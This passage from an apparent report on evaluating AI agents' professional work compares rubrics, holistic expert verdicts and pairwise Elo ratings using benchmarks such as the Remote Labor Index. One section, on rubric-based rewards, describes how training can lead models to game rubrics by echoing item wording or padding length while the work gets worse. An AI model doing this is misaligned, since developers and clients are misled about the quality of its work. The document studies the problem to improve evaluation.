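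A good rubric can also improve the work itself. *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* (Deng, 2026) describes a system that writes a rubric before a research agent starts. It breaks a vague request into goals, consults the literature and the available data, and writes items that the agent later uses to check and revise its report. On one benchmark, this raised scores by an average of 2.08 points across three models and 2.95 points across three agent programs. On 20 tasks from another benchmark, the average gain was 16.8 points. The rubric spelled out analyses that the original request had left implicit. These are all benchmark scores, so it's unclear whether a scientist would have accepted more of the finished reports.

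Sadler doubts that any list can be complete. Even if he is right, a better list might still catch most of what matters to a client.

### Giving critical items a veto

Averaging errors are the easiest to repair because the evaluator only has to change the formula. The most common scoring method in *Agents' Last Exam* is a gate like the one in the machining task, with a yes-or-no check such as whether the file opens without an error. The arithmetic ensures that a high score can't hide a fault the gate checks for.

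The cost is that one wrong mark can now give sound work a zero. The AI judge in MBABench-2.0 wrongly failed 1.82% of the items that a workbook met. If a rubric had five veto items and the errors were independent, a perfect workbook would fail with probability

$$1 - 0.9818^5 \approx 0.09$$

That is much better than the 86% that would result if every item in that benchmark had a veto, but it's still one perfect workbook in eleven. Vetoes are safest when they are few and a program can check them.

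Some rubrics use penalties instead, which are weaker. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial documents, subtracts points for "catastrophic failures". Its largest weight is 5, and a typical rubric has about 40 ordinary items, worth roughly 70 to 85 points in total going by the intended mix of weights. An otherwise perfect report with one catastrophic failure would therefore still score about 93 or 94 out of 100, which is an averaging error.

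Penalties help when the ordinary items are too easy to separate the best models. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the score differences between the leading models in two medical benchmarks.

### Mandatory items, optional items and partial credit

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that search the web and write long reports. Its 2,593 items cover 101 requests and took more than 2,800 hours to write, a little over an hour each. Each item has a weight between −5 and 5. Items weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory, and the rest are optional. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the core requirements or solid work that lacks polish.

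In the overall score, however, a mandatory item just counts for more, so an agent can miss one and make up the points elsewhere. The distinction therefore helps with averaging errors only if the evaluator reports the mandatory items separately or fails any work that misses one.

The rubrics also address omissions by including implicit requirements, which are points a well-informed person would expect even if the request doesn't mention them. For instance, a good explanation of a medical treatment would mention side effects or costs. Implicit requirements and synthesis (connecting information from several sources) together accounted for 45–50% of the agents' failures. Most of the implicit items that agents failed were optional. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that agents meet basic unstated expectations but miss the finer points that distinguish professional from adequate work.

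This is good evidence that people can write down many unstated expectations and that agents often miss them. The 45–50% figure is harder to interpret because it is a share of all failed items. It partly depends on how many items of each kind the authors wrote, and they wrote a lot of implicit ones. The authors had strong science and technology backgrounds and chose familiar topics but weren't necessarily specialists, so a tax lawyer or a doctor might have listed different expectations.

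Partial credit was less successful. Letting graders mark an item as partially satisfied, for half its points, raised the top agent's score from 61.5% to 67.7% but left the order of the three agents unchanged. Agreement between human and AI graders fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.53–0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because graders have more ways to disagree with three marks than with two, but they probably also marked more items wrongly.

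Adding a few short examples to each item raised agreement by about one to four points, but having a language model expand and rephrase the items lowered it by 15 to 22 points. An evaluator who wants fewer wrong marks should probably add an example and leave the rest of the item unchanged.

### Taking items from real documents

FinProBench's authors reason that professionals follow many standards that no client would think to put in a request. Brokers' research reports, for example, invariably include a section on risks. The researchers find these standards in four stages:

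1. They collect at least 20 real documents for each occupation, from at least three institutions.
2. A language model identifies the standards that each document follows and keeps those found in at least 60% of the documents.
3. The standards become weighted items.
4. A series of checks tests the rubric, including whether it can tell a real document from a deliberately worsened one and whether two evaluators agree on the marks.

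The main target is omission, which Wang and colleagues tested fairly directly. They extracted standards from a separate set of professional documents and measured how many their rubrics covered. For 30 occupations that produce familiar kinds of documents, their rubrics covered 90.7% of the standards, compared with 89.2% for a rubric of similar length that a model wrote from the request alone. For 27 occupations with specialised formats, the figures were 99.1% and 78.0%. Real documents therefore helped a lot where a model was unlikely to know the conventions already.

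The documents are public and come from China's financial industry, so they may not reveal standards that apply to internal work. A finished document also doesn't easily show which bad ideas its author rejected.

Wang and colleagues chose not to split every requirement into single facts, because a complex financial task could then need more than 1,000 items. One of their items gives 0 to 4 points for covering four measures of investment risk. Their rubrics have 38 to 49 items, so each item is diluted less than it would be in a list of 150. In the published scores, however, an item counts as met if the report earns at least half its points. A report with two of the four risk measures would apparently get the same credit as one with all four.

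To reduce wrong marking, the researchers require a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75 between two evaluators, who can be people or AI judges. Four AI judges later reached a kappa of 0.76 (a version for more than two graders) and agreed on 89.5% of marks. A fixed threshold like this has an odd side effect. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two graders agree on 95% of marks. If each marks half the items as met, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.90. If each marks 95% of the items as met, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.47. *EvidenceAgentBench* warns about this and reports other measures of agreement beside kappa. With a strict gate of 0.75, a perfectly clear rubric could fail because the work it graded was good.

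The gate can also create omissions, because the researchers revise or remove items with low agreement. They might remove an item such as "the conclusion follows convincingly from the analysis", even though a client would care more about it than about most of the remaining items.

The least reassuring result is that rubrics barely separated professionals' work from agents' work. Wang and colleagues scored real professional documents and three agents' documents on 20 tasks, using rubrics they had derived from other documents of the same type. The professionals averaged 73.7 and the agents between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. If the human documents were acceptable to the institutions that published them, acceptable work can miss about a quarter of the available points. No practitioner judged the documents, so it isn't possible to say whether the agents' work was almost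 as good or the rubrics failed to capture a difference.

### How many experts does a list need?

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) combined the analyses in 3,079 Chinese financial research reports into rubrics for 99 types of research. A typical report covered only 54% of the questions that reports of its type regularly address. Three reports together covered 79%, and ten covered 96%.

A rubric that relies on one expert's report is lenient even when the report is good, because an agent loses no points for skipping an analysis that the expert also skipped. When the researchers kept only the questions that each task's source report supported, agents' scores rose by 10.5 points on average, and their ranking changed considerably.

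However, experts may have had good reasons for skipping those analyses. Some questions don't matter for a given company, and a short review has less room than a full company study. Most real professional reports would fail if they had to satisfy every item on the combined list. Pooling many experts' work reduces omissions, but the resulting list includes everything experts sometimes do, which is more than a client needs for any one job.

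The list is also structured differently. Each rubric starts with questions, each question has required results, and each result has yes-or-no checks. For an oil producer, one question is whether it has a lasting advantage over its competitors, and a required result is a comparison with named competitors on comparable measures. If the report uses an industry average instead, it gets zero for that result. This small veto stops a report from collecting points for something that only resembles the right analysis. But the two AI judges applied it to only about 1% and 0.6% of the results they checked.

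The score averages the checks within each result, then the results within each question, so adding ten checks to one question doesn't give it more weight. This prevents one form of dilution, but strengths on other questions can still offset a fatal flaw.

*RubricAtlas* also tested whether the score responds to content by deleting the passages that answered one question. One judge's average score for the affected questions fell from 0.64 to 0.21, and the other's from 0.57 to 0.19. Padding the reports with irrelevant or duplicated text had no detectable effect, although the test could rule out only gains above about three points. The paper did not test padding with on-topic text that has no substance, which is a more plausible way for a model to pad a report.

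All of this measures only whether an analysis is present, so a report could compare an oil producer with named competitors, get every figure wrong, and still meet the item. The researchers tried to check reasoning separately with ten general rules, but the two judges hardly agreed on which reports broke them (median kappa 0.16). The researchers also didn't compare their structured rubrics with flat lists, so it's hard to know how much the structure helped.

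### Problems that the client never mentioned

In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, a client called Anna wants to sell her flat. She moved out in August 2024 and asks whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. A sale on either date would qualify for an exclusion of up to $250,000 of the gain. But the owner must usually have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and selling took another year, she could lose the exclusion.

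A tax adviser should tell Anna about a deadline she didn't ask about. OpenAI's Astra omitted it in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus included it every time. In another task, the client believes the company operates only in Alabama, but its crew log shows jobs in five states.

Tax experts created these situations, the records and the grading criteria, and other experts reviewed them. Their criteria can therefore include items that a list taken from the client's request would omit. The results for Astra and Opus show that such an item can separate two strong models, but they don't show how complete the lists are. An expert who builds a task around a hidden deadline already knows about it, whereas an adviser with a real client has to work out what might be hidden.

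The pass rule reintroduces some averaging because an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the task's criteria. A rubric with 40 criteria would therefore allow two misses. If the criterion about the deadline were one of them, Astra's advice to Anna could still pass. Surge AI could prevent this by failing any attempt that misses one of a few consequential criteria.

The rule is so strict that few attempts pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at all 50 tasks, first and third place differ by four attempts out of 250. Elsewhere, Opus told a separating couple that they weren't legally married and based its retirement advice on that claim without verifying it.

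### How can anyone tell whether a rubric is good?

An evaluator can look for defects before anyone uses the rubric. Aich and colleagues list nine:

- subjective language
- claims that a grader has no way to verify
- several demands in one item
- missing items
- items that don't fit the task
- rigid items that reject valid alternatives
- repeated items
- items that are easy to game
- badly chosen weights

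Missing items cause omissions, and bad weights make averaging errors worse. Subjective or unverifiable items are likely to lead to wrong marking.

One of their measures is the content validity ratio, which comes from research on educational and workplace tests. Each of $N$ experts decides whether an item is essential. If $n$ of them say yes, the ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

With five experts, four votes give a ratio of 0.6 and two votes give −0.2. An item with a negative ratio is a candidate for removal or a lower weight. The ratio can't reveal missing items, so Aich and colleagues also compare the whole list with a list of the task's objectives. These judgements, like those behind their results on weights, came from simulated experts, so the ratios measure a language model's opinion.

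To test their measures, they deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics to produce 720 faulty versions. In 75.0% of cases in the main experiment, a statistical classifier correctly identified which of eight defects they had introduced. Random guessing would have been right in 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, when asked to name the defect directly, was right in 56.7%. It was especially bad at recognising sound rubrics, correctly identifying only 18% of them. But the classifier had a big advantage because it could compare each damaged rubric's measurements with those of the intact original, which an evaluator with a new rubric doesn't have.

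The measures can also improve when a rubric gets worse. Merging several items into one made the remaining items look more relevant on average, but it left graders with compound statements that are harder to mark.

A more practical test is whether the rubric leads graders to the right conclusion. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairwise comparisons, to test how reliable rubric-based grading is. FinProBench cites a 27% gap on RubricBench between rubrics written by language models and those written by experts. Steunebrink recommends first trying out a rubric with human judges and using control submissions, whose quality is already known.

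Controls take little work and can reveal flaws in a rubric. The unchanged input workbook that scored around 50% in MBABench-2.0 is one, because it shows how many points an agent can get for doing nothing. For the eight-item merger rubric, the obvious control is the workbook full of typed-in numbers. If that workbook scores 100%, the rubric isn't ready. Controls can also expose grading errors, and *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) provides a dataset for testing the graders that apply rubrics to agents' files.

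### Would objective checks be better?

Agents' Last Exam argues instead that benchmarks of valuable work depend too much on expensive human judgement, and that a program should do the grading wherever possible. Experts submitted projects they had already completed, and the researchers turned them into tasks with reference files and scoring code. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields.

The researchers reject a task, such as "Design an RPG game with monsters", if the only way to score it is to ask a model whether the result looks correct. They prefer asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, because a program can play both versions with the same inputs and compare the maps, characters and events. When they need an AI judge, for a video or a rendered scene, they ask it narrow yes-or-no questions about visible evidence.

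This largely solves wrong marking, provided the scoring code is right. Experts check that the permitted range for each answer is neither too narrow nor too wide. The results also show that agents' failures aren't only a matter of taste. In June 2026, the best combination of model and agent program fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. Even on the easiest level, it passed 38.1% but averaged a score of 64.7%, so objective checks still leave a difference between partial credit and finished work.

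But someone who commissions a game usually wants a new one. By excluding open-ended design, *Agents' Last Exam* avoids most cases where a list is likely to omit something important. It can usefully show that an agent can operate the software and copy a design accurately, but an agent could do both very well and still design a dull game. Checks against a reference can also reject defensible alternatives, as the 5% range around one banker's valuation of Uber did.

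A mixed approach seems more sensible for most work. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check explicit requirements and an AI judge with a rubric to assess the correctness, completeness and quality of the files. Its 200 tasks come from real users' sessions, which rarely have a reference answer. For a merger model, a program could check the balance sheet and formulas so that a banker could spend time reviewing the forecast.

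### What happens when models train on rubrics?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In maths, a program can set the reward by checking the final answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) extended the method to tasks that a program can't check this way. A judge marks each answer against a rubric, and the marks determine the reward.

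Aich and colleagues cite that paper among studies in which training on rubrics improved models. *RAR^2* (2026), a later study of the same approach, also measures its results with rubrics. An AI judge marks each item three times, and the score is based on the weighted sum of the marks. A gain in this score shows that a model has learned to meet more items on new requests. Its answers may also be better, but that depends on how well the items describe a good answer.

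When merely naming a relevant point raises the reward, training can encourage answers that match the wording of the rubric items. For example, the medical models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* got worse on the physicians' separate items.

Meta's researchers found a similar problem with scientific writing. They removed a section from a published computer-science paper, had a model write a replacement, and asked AI judges to compare the two. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that the judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a standard rubric, the judge scored the model's version higher every time. The expert's version may not have been better in every case, but training on this rubric wouldn't reward a model for writing more like the experts.

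Meta then developed rubrics that favour the expert originals and reported substantial gains for a model trained on those rubrics. This is promising because it corrects the rubrics against work that professionals published. But the human evidence is thin, with only 38 judgements, 18 of which came from the authors rating sections of their own papers.

Length is also easy to exploit. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, longer reports tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three agents. RubricAtlas reports a similar pattern. Longer reports often contain more useful information, so this doesn't prove that graders reward padding. But training reinforces whatever raises the reward, and an extra paragraph that mentions five more topics may meet another item or two. The training method in *RAR^2* penalizes length.

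FinProBench links its items to make them harder to game. A later step in a calculation earns credit only if it is consistent with the earlier steps, so a plausible final figure isn't enough. The researchers haven't reported what happens when a model trains on such a rubric. Aich and colleagues propose training models on sound and deliberately damaged rubrics and comparing what they learn. *Rubrics Survey* (2026) lists the gaming of rubric rewards as an open question. For now, a developer can keep some expert-written items out of training, as the medical study did. If the training score rises while the score on those items falls, the model is probably learning to match the rubric's wording while its work gets worse.

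## Does holistic expert judgement do better?

Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but were disappointed with them, so they instead asked evaluators for a single holistic verdict on each freelance project.

### Where did the projects come from?

The index has 240 projects, most of them from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers there and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site. Each project has a client's brief, any input files, and the reference deliverable the professional produced. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the longest took 450 hours. Altogether the projects took over 6,000 hours and were worth about $144,000.

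The researchers left out work that requires a team or conversations with the client, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Including those categories would probably have raised the scores from the start, so the index doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

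One brief shows why the researchers found items hard to write. The client wants a browser game called Mega Merge, in which players combine falling objects. A grader could easily check that the files total less than 5 MB, the score appears at the top of the screen and the game works with touch and mouse. But the brief also asks for relaxing music and a "gratifying merging sound", and someone has to play the game to judge those.

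### How do the evaluators decide?

The evaluators are trained workers and subject experts. They read the brief, study the reference deliverable and then open the agent's files. They know which work is the human's, and each gives the agent's work one of three ratings:

| Rating | Meaning | Counts as a success? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls short of the reference, and a reasonable client would not accept it | No |
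| 2 | Satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it | Yes |
| 3 | Same as 2, and its overall quality is higher than the reference's | Yes |

Three people evaluate the work independently, and each writes a justification. The majority decides whether the agent succeeded, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects on which it did.

An evaluator who finds a flaw that makes the work unusable can fail it outright, so strengths elsewhere don't offset the flaw. Evaluators can also reject work for a fault that nobody anticipated, which reduces omissions. They can still overlook a fault, as the bankers did when they forgot to check for formulas.

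Mazeika and colleagues give speed as another reason for avoiding rubrics. A trained evaluator can go straight to the biggest problem without working through a long list. They compare holistic judgement to how experts review scientific papers and grant applications.

However, the index never graded the same deliverables both ways. The rejected work might have scored 90% on a good rubric, or 20%, in which case the two methods would have agreed. Many of the failures in 2025 would have lost marks on almost any rubric. The index's low rates therefore don't by themselves show that rubrics inflate scores.

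The rating scale also has no obvious place for work that is slightly worse than the reference but still acceptable. The researchers partly deal with this by telling evaluators to allow a "zone of acceptable error", so an agent can leave out a minor feature if the professional did too. But a client might accept a somewhat plainer logo at a much lower price. In 2025 the agents' deliverables cost an average of $2.34 to generate, and the scale doesn't account for that saving.

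### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. By spring 2026 the record was 4.17%, and in July the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, a figure that *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes from Anthropic's published comparisons.

The published rates match whole numbers of projects out of 240. The last column in this table gives a rough 95% range for each rate, treating the projects as a random sample of similar work:

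| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2–7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5–13% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16–26% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 17–27% |
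| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, gives no confidence intervals. The early increase from 2.5% to 4.17% was only four projects and could easily be luck, but chance can't plausibly explain the increase from 15.8% to 41.3%.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, based on only the 218 projects that evaluators had graded before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% suggests that it passed three of them.

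The agents' limits and tools also changed. In 2025 each project had a spending limit of $30, and the agents that operated a desktop had an hour by default. For the July 2026 results, the Center allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. It also gave agents better software, a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one, and the second agent that criticises each deliverable.

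A higher spending limit alone wouldn't have helped the 2025 agents, since none of them reached $30. The critic probably matters more, because it gives an agent a reason to keep spending, though the Center doesn't say how much it helps. Some of the rise between spring and July may come from better conditions, and rerunning an older model under the new ones would show how much. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both ran in July under nearly the same conditions. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects.

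Different ways of judging work can also favour different models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus 5.5 still outperforms Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, where a judge evaluates the deliverables. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. These tests use different tasks, so the different results don't show which way of judging is better, but a buyer who looked at only one test could easily choose the wrong model.

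### Is 94.4% agreement good?

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a deliverable succeeded. That sounds excellent, but almost everything failed, so agreement was easy. Suppose two graders each fail 97% of deliverables at random, without looking at them. They will agree whenever both fail a deliverable or both pass it:

$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.94$$

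So two people could have matched the reported figure without opening a file. The researchers don't report a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa. They also don't define the 94.4%, which could be the agreement between pairs of evaluators or between each evaluator and the majority.

The evaluators clearly did better than chance, though. If three graders each pass a share $r$ of deliverables at random, at least two of them will pass the same one with probability

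$$3r^2(1-r) + r^3$$

For $r$ = 3%, this is about 0.26%, or less than one project in 240. The six main agents at launch actually averaged about four successes each, so evaluators tended to pass the same deliverables.

It's possible to estimate kappa if the 94.4% refers to pairs of evaluators. In a 2–1 vote, two of the three pairs disagree. A disagreement rate of 5.6% between pairs therefore means that about 8.4% of deliverables had a split vote. Only 1.7% of all deliverables at launch succeeded, so in most split votes one evaluator must have accepted work that the other two rejected. Kappa would be about 0.35 if every success was unanimous and 0.14 if every success had one dissenter. Both values are low. (This assumes that the researchers' later checks overturned few of the votes.)

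On the same assumption, counting a project as complete when at least one evaluator accepted it would have raised the average rate from 1.7% to between 8% and 10%. The rate would still have been low, but it depended heavily on the voting rule.

Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, so the successes are probably real. Two of the researchers also regraded deliverables from 50 randomly chosen projects to look for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, and found none. With a sample of 50, however, the true error rate could be as high as 5.8%. If evaluators had wrongly rejected that share of Manus's failed deliverables, its true success rate would have been about 8% rather than the reported 2.5%.

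At Fable 5.2's success rate, two graders marking at random would agree only about 52% of the time, so 94% agreement would be much more informative now. But the Center gave no new agreement figure with its July results, and Scale Labs still lists the original 94.4%. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work improves, because the remaining faults will be harder to spot. They suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

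The ratings in BankerToolBench suggest they're right to expect this. Bankers often disagreed about which workbooks were close to usable, and those workbooks were better than most of what the index's evaluators saw in 2025.

### How much do expert verdicts cost?

Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average. If three people evaluate all 240 projects, one agent takes

$$240 \times 3 \times 11.4 \text{ minutes} \approx 137 \text{ hours}$$

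At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, that comes to about $5,500, or $23 per project. Judging a deliverable in 2025 therefore cost roughly ten times as much as generating it. Scale Labs acknowledges that manual evaluation is slow and expensive, which makes it hard to test new agents often.

Rubrics can cost even more, but most of the cost is upfront. The experts who wrote rubrics for the research-report benchmark by Sharma and colleagues spent about 28 hours on each request. At that rate, rubrics for the index's 240 projects would take around 6,650 hours, enough to judge nearly 50 agents holistically. The leaderboard listed 15 agents in July 2026, so holistic judgement was probably cheaper for the index, though simpler rubrics would cost less. A company that tests a new version of its agent every day would soon spend less by using rubrics with an AI judge.

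Holistic judgement also takes longer as agents improve. Evaluators worked quickly in 2025 because many deliverables had obvious faults and they could stop at the first fatal one. They would need to inspect a nearly perfect set of architectural drawings much more carefully. At an hour per evaluation, which is less than the average for a GDPval comparison, evaluating one agent would take 720 hours.

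### Would another client agree?

One evaluator may like a logo that another finds dull. Mazeika and colleagues try to limit the effect of personal taste by asking what a reasonable client would accept, with the professional's work as an example. This question helps when a file is corrupt or half the job is missing. It probably helps less with matters of taste, because reasonable clients also disagree, as the designers in *TASTE* did about colour harmony.

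The index also doesn't score a second human's work on the same projects. Another freelancer could do a job well and still be rated below the reference, because the original freelancer may have chosen to sell one of their better projects. This makes it hard to compare a rate of 41.3% with ordinary professional work. If a second group of professionals succeeded on 80% of the projects, 41.3% would be about half the human rate. Mazeika and colleagues could measure this rate by commissioning new human work for a few dozen projects and mixing it with the agents' deliverables.

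Mixing the work would also show whether evaluators are biased against AI. They currently know that the alternative deliverable comes from an agent, and their training covers common AI faults, such as unreadable text in images. This makes them better at finding real faults, but they may judge an odd design choice more harshly than if a person had made it.

First impressions can also favour the agent. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have been impressed. Evaluators have about 11 minutes to judge work that typically took a professional more than a day, so they can't open and test everything, and having three of them doesn't help if all three skip the same file.

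Standards can also drift over time. Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions and audited the evaluators until they agreed at least 85% of the time on a sample of projects, and the final version produced the 94.4%. But evaluators who have seen hundreds of poor animations might start to accept a mediocre one, or they might become stricter as agents improve. A rubric's wording stays the same, but graders can still change how they interpret it, as Shankar and colleagues observed. Evaluators could check for drift by regrading some of the 2025 deliverables alongside new work. The published results include no such check, so it's unclear whether evaluators in November 2026 applied the same standard as those in October 2025.

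### What can an outsider check?

Only ten of the 240 projects are public. The rest are private so that developers can't train models on them, but this means outsiders can't check the verdicts either. Epoch AI labels the index "Not enough info" in its list of benchmarks. The label doesn't mean that Epoch found the index flawed, since Mantell and Stewart say that several other benchmarks Epoch reviewed also lacked enough information for a verdict.

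Mazeika and colleagues did publish the software and instructions that evaluators use, along with examples of good and bad work. They could also release the evaluators' written justifications for the private projects, with identifying details removed. An outsider could then see why evaluators rejected the work, but could not check whether they were right.

A bare verdict isn't much use to a developer either, because a corrupt file and a nearly perfect animation get the same rating, and an agent can improve a great deal without completing one more project. The written justifications help, since Mazeika and colleagues used them to sort failures into four broad categories. But a category like "poor quality" is too broad to show a developer what to fix, unlike a failed rubric item such as "the voiceover matches the animation".

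A single verdict may be enough for a client who needs an advertisement and wants to know whether the agent can deliver a usable one. The automation rate comes much closer to measuring that than the share of rubric items met.

### What did researchers find in education?

Education researchers have compared holistic and itemised marking for decades, and their results are somewhat more favourable to rubrics. Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies in *The use of scoring rubrics* and concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially if they score separate aspects of the work, suit the particular task and come with examples or training for markers.

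They also concluded that using a rubric doesn't by itself make marks valid. Marks are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Two teachers can agree perfectly on how many sources an essay cites and both miss that its argument makes no sense.

They also found that separate marks for different aspects were often preferable to a single overall mark, but perhaps not when the marker added them up at the end, as AI benchmarks almost always do.

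Jonsson, Balan and Hartell (2021) tested the difference more directly in *Analytic or holistic?*. Some Swedish teachers graded a student's assignments one by one before deciding on a final grade, while others looked at all the student's work together. Teachers who graded the assignments separately agreed with each other more. The difference was statistically significant in English as a foreign language, and there was a weaker tendency in the same direction in mathematics. However, the teachers who judged everything together referred to the criteria more often when they explained their grades. The study compared ways of combining whole assignments, so it is only indirect evidence about splitting one assignment into yes-or-no items.

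*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) found that much of the criticism of rubrics was based on anecdotes and personal experience. Mazeika and colleagues' remark about their own trial rubrics has a similar weakness.

This research applies only partly to AI agents. Most classroom rubrics leave the teacher more room for judgement than a yes-or-no list does, and students rarely hand in an empty file or an 8-second video, as AI agents sometimes do. But the research suggests that some of the benefits of rubrics come from the accompanying examples and training. The Remote Labor Index has both, with a finished professional deliverable for every project and instructions that the researchers revised until evaluators mostly agreed.

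Even if holistic evaluators are less reliable than rubric graders, in that they agree with each other less often, they may still predict the client's decision better. Teachers can't easily test this because, as Sadler points out, there is no independent way to find an essay's true grade. Freelance work often has a real client who paid for the original and could say whether they would have accepted the agent's version, but the index's evaluators have to imagine that client's answer.

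## Does pairwise comparison do better?

In pairwise comparison, judges only have to pick the better of two deliverables. That is easier than deciding whether a reasonable client would accept a deliverable, as the Remote Labor Index requires.

Like holistic judgement, pairwise comparison lets a fatal fault outweigh many small strengths and lets judges consider faults that no rubric item mentions. But judges can still overlook things, and a banker may prefer a workbook without formulas because it looks tidier.

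### From Thurstone's law to Elo ratings

Pairwise comparison comes from psychology, where Louis Thurstone published his "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, he observed that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can rate one on its own. He assumed that a person's impression of each thing varies around an average. If the averages are far apart, people nearly always choose the same one, and if they are close, the choices split. The proportion choosing each one therefore shows how far apart the two things are, without anyone scoring either.

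Education researchers later applied this to marking. Teachers compare pairs of essays, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. In 2012 Alastair Pollitt described an adaptive version, in which software uses the choices so far to decide which essays to pair next.

The usual model today is the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each deliverable (or each agent) a strength $\theta$, and the probability that A beats B is

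$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

A computer finds the strengths that make the judges' actual choices most likely. Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same idea on a different scale. If A's rating is $R_A$ and B's is $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose one agent is rated 1,100 and another 1,000. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56. The first agent should therefore win 1/1.56 of the comparisons, or about 64%, and the second should win about 36%.

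| Elo lead | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Pairwise ratings can be less accurate when some agents have had more comparisons than others, as happens when a new one joins a leaderboard. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which researchers ranked AI models with several rating systems, using part of two sets of crowd votes, then checked the rankings against the remaining votes. Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, was the most consistent when the numbers were uneven.

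### Where is the pass mark?

Only differences between ratings matter in these formulas. If an evaluator adds 500 points to every agent's rating, the predicted results stay the same. A rating of 1,800 therefore doesn't mean the work is good.

Suppose three agents each build a merger workbook with typed-in numbers instead of formulas. Bankers compare the workbooks and mostly prefer the first because it has the clearest layout. The agent that built it gets the highest rating, although no bank would use any of the three. A rubric with an item on formulas would at least record that all three failed that item.

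An evaluator can fix this by including a professional's work among the deliverables. An agent rated above the professional wins more than half of the comparisons between them. If a client would accept the professional's work, the rating gives some evidence of how the agent's work compares with a professional standard.

Scores on GDPval-AA, a version of OpenAI's GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, depend heavily on the reference point for their meaning. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale to a human baseline, but the current version instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 1,866, on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. By the ordinary Elo formula, it should beat the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time. That estimate helps someone choose between the two models, but a client can't use it to judge whether either model's work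 is fit to use.

### Fifty-one lawyers try both methods

*JudgmentBench* (Yang et al.) is the most direct comparison of the two methods on professional work. It uses 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to resemble work at large law firms. Sixteen tasks involve transactions, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and 14 involve litigation, such as writing questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 items for each task. Some items subtract points for faults such as made-up information.

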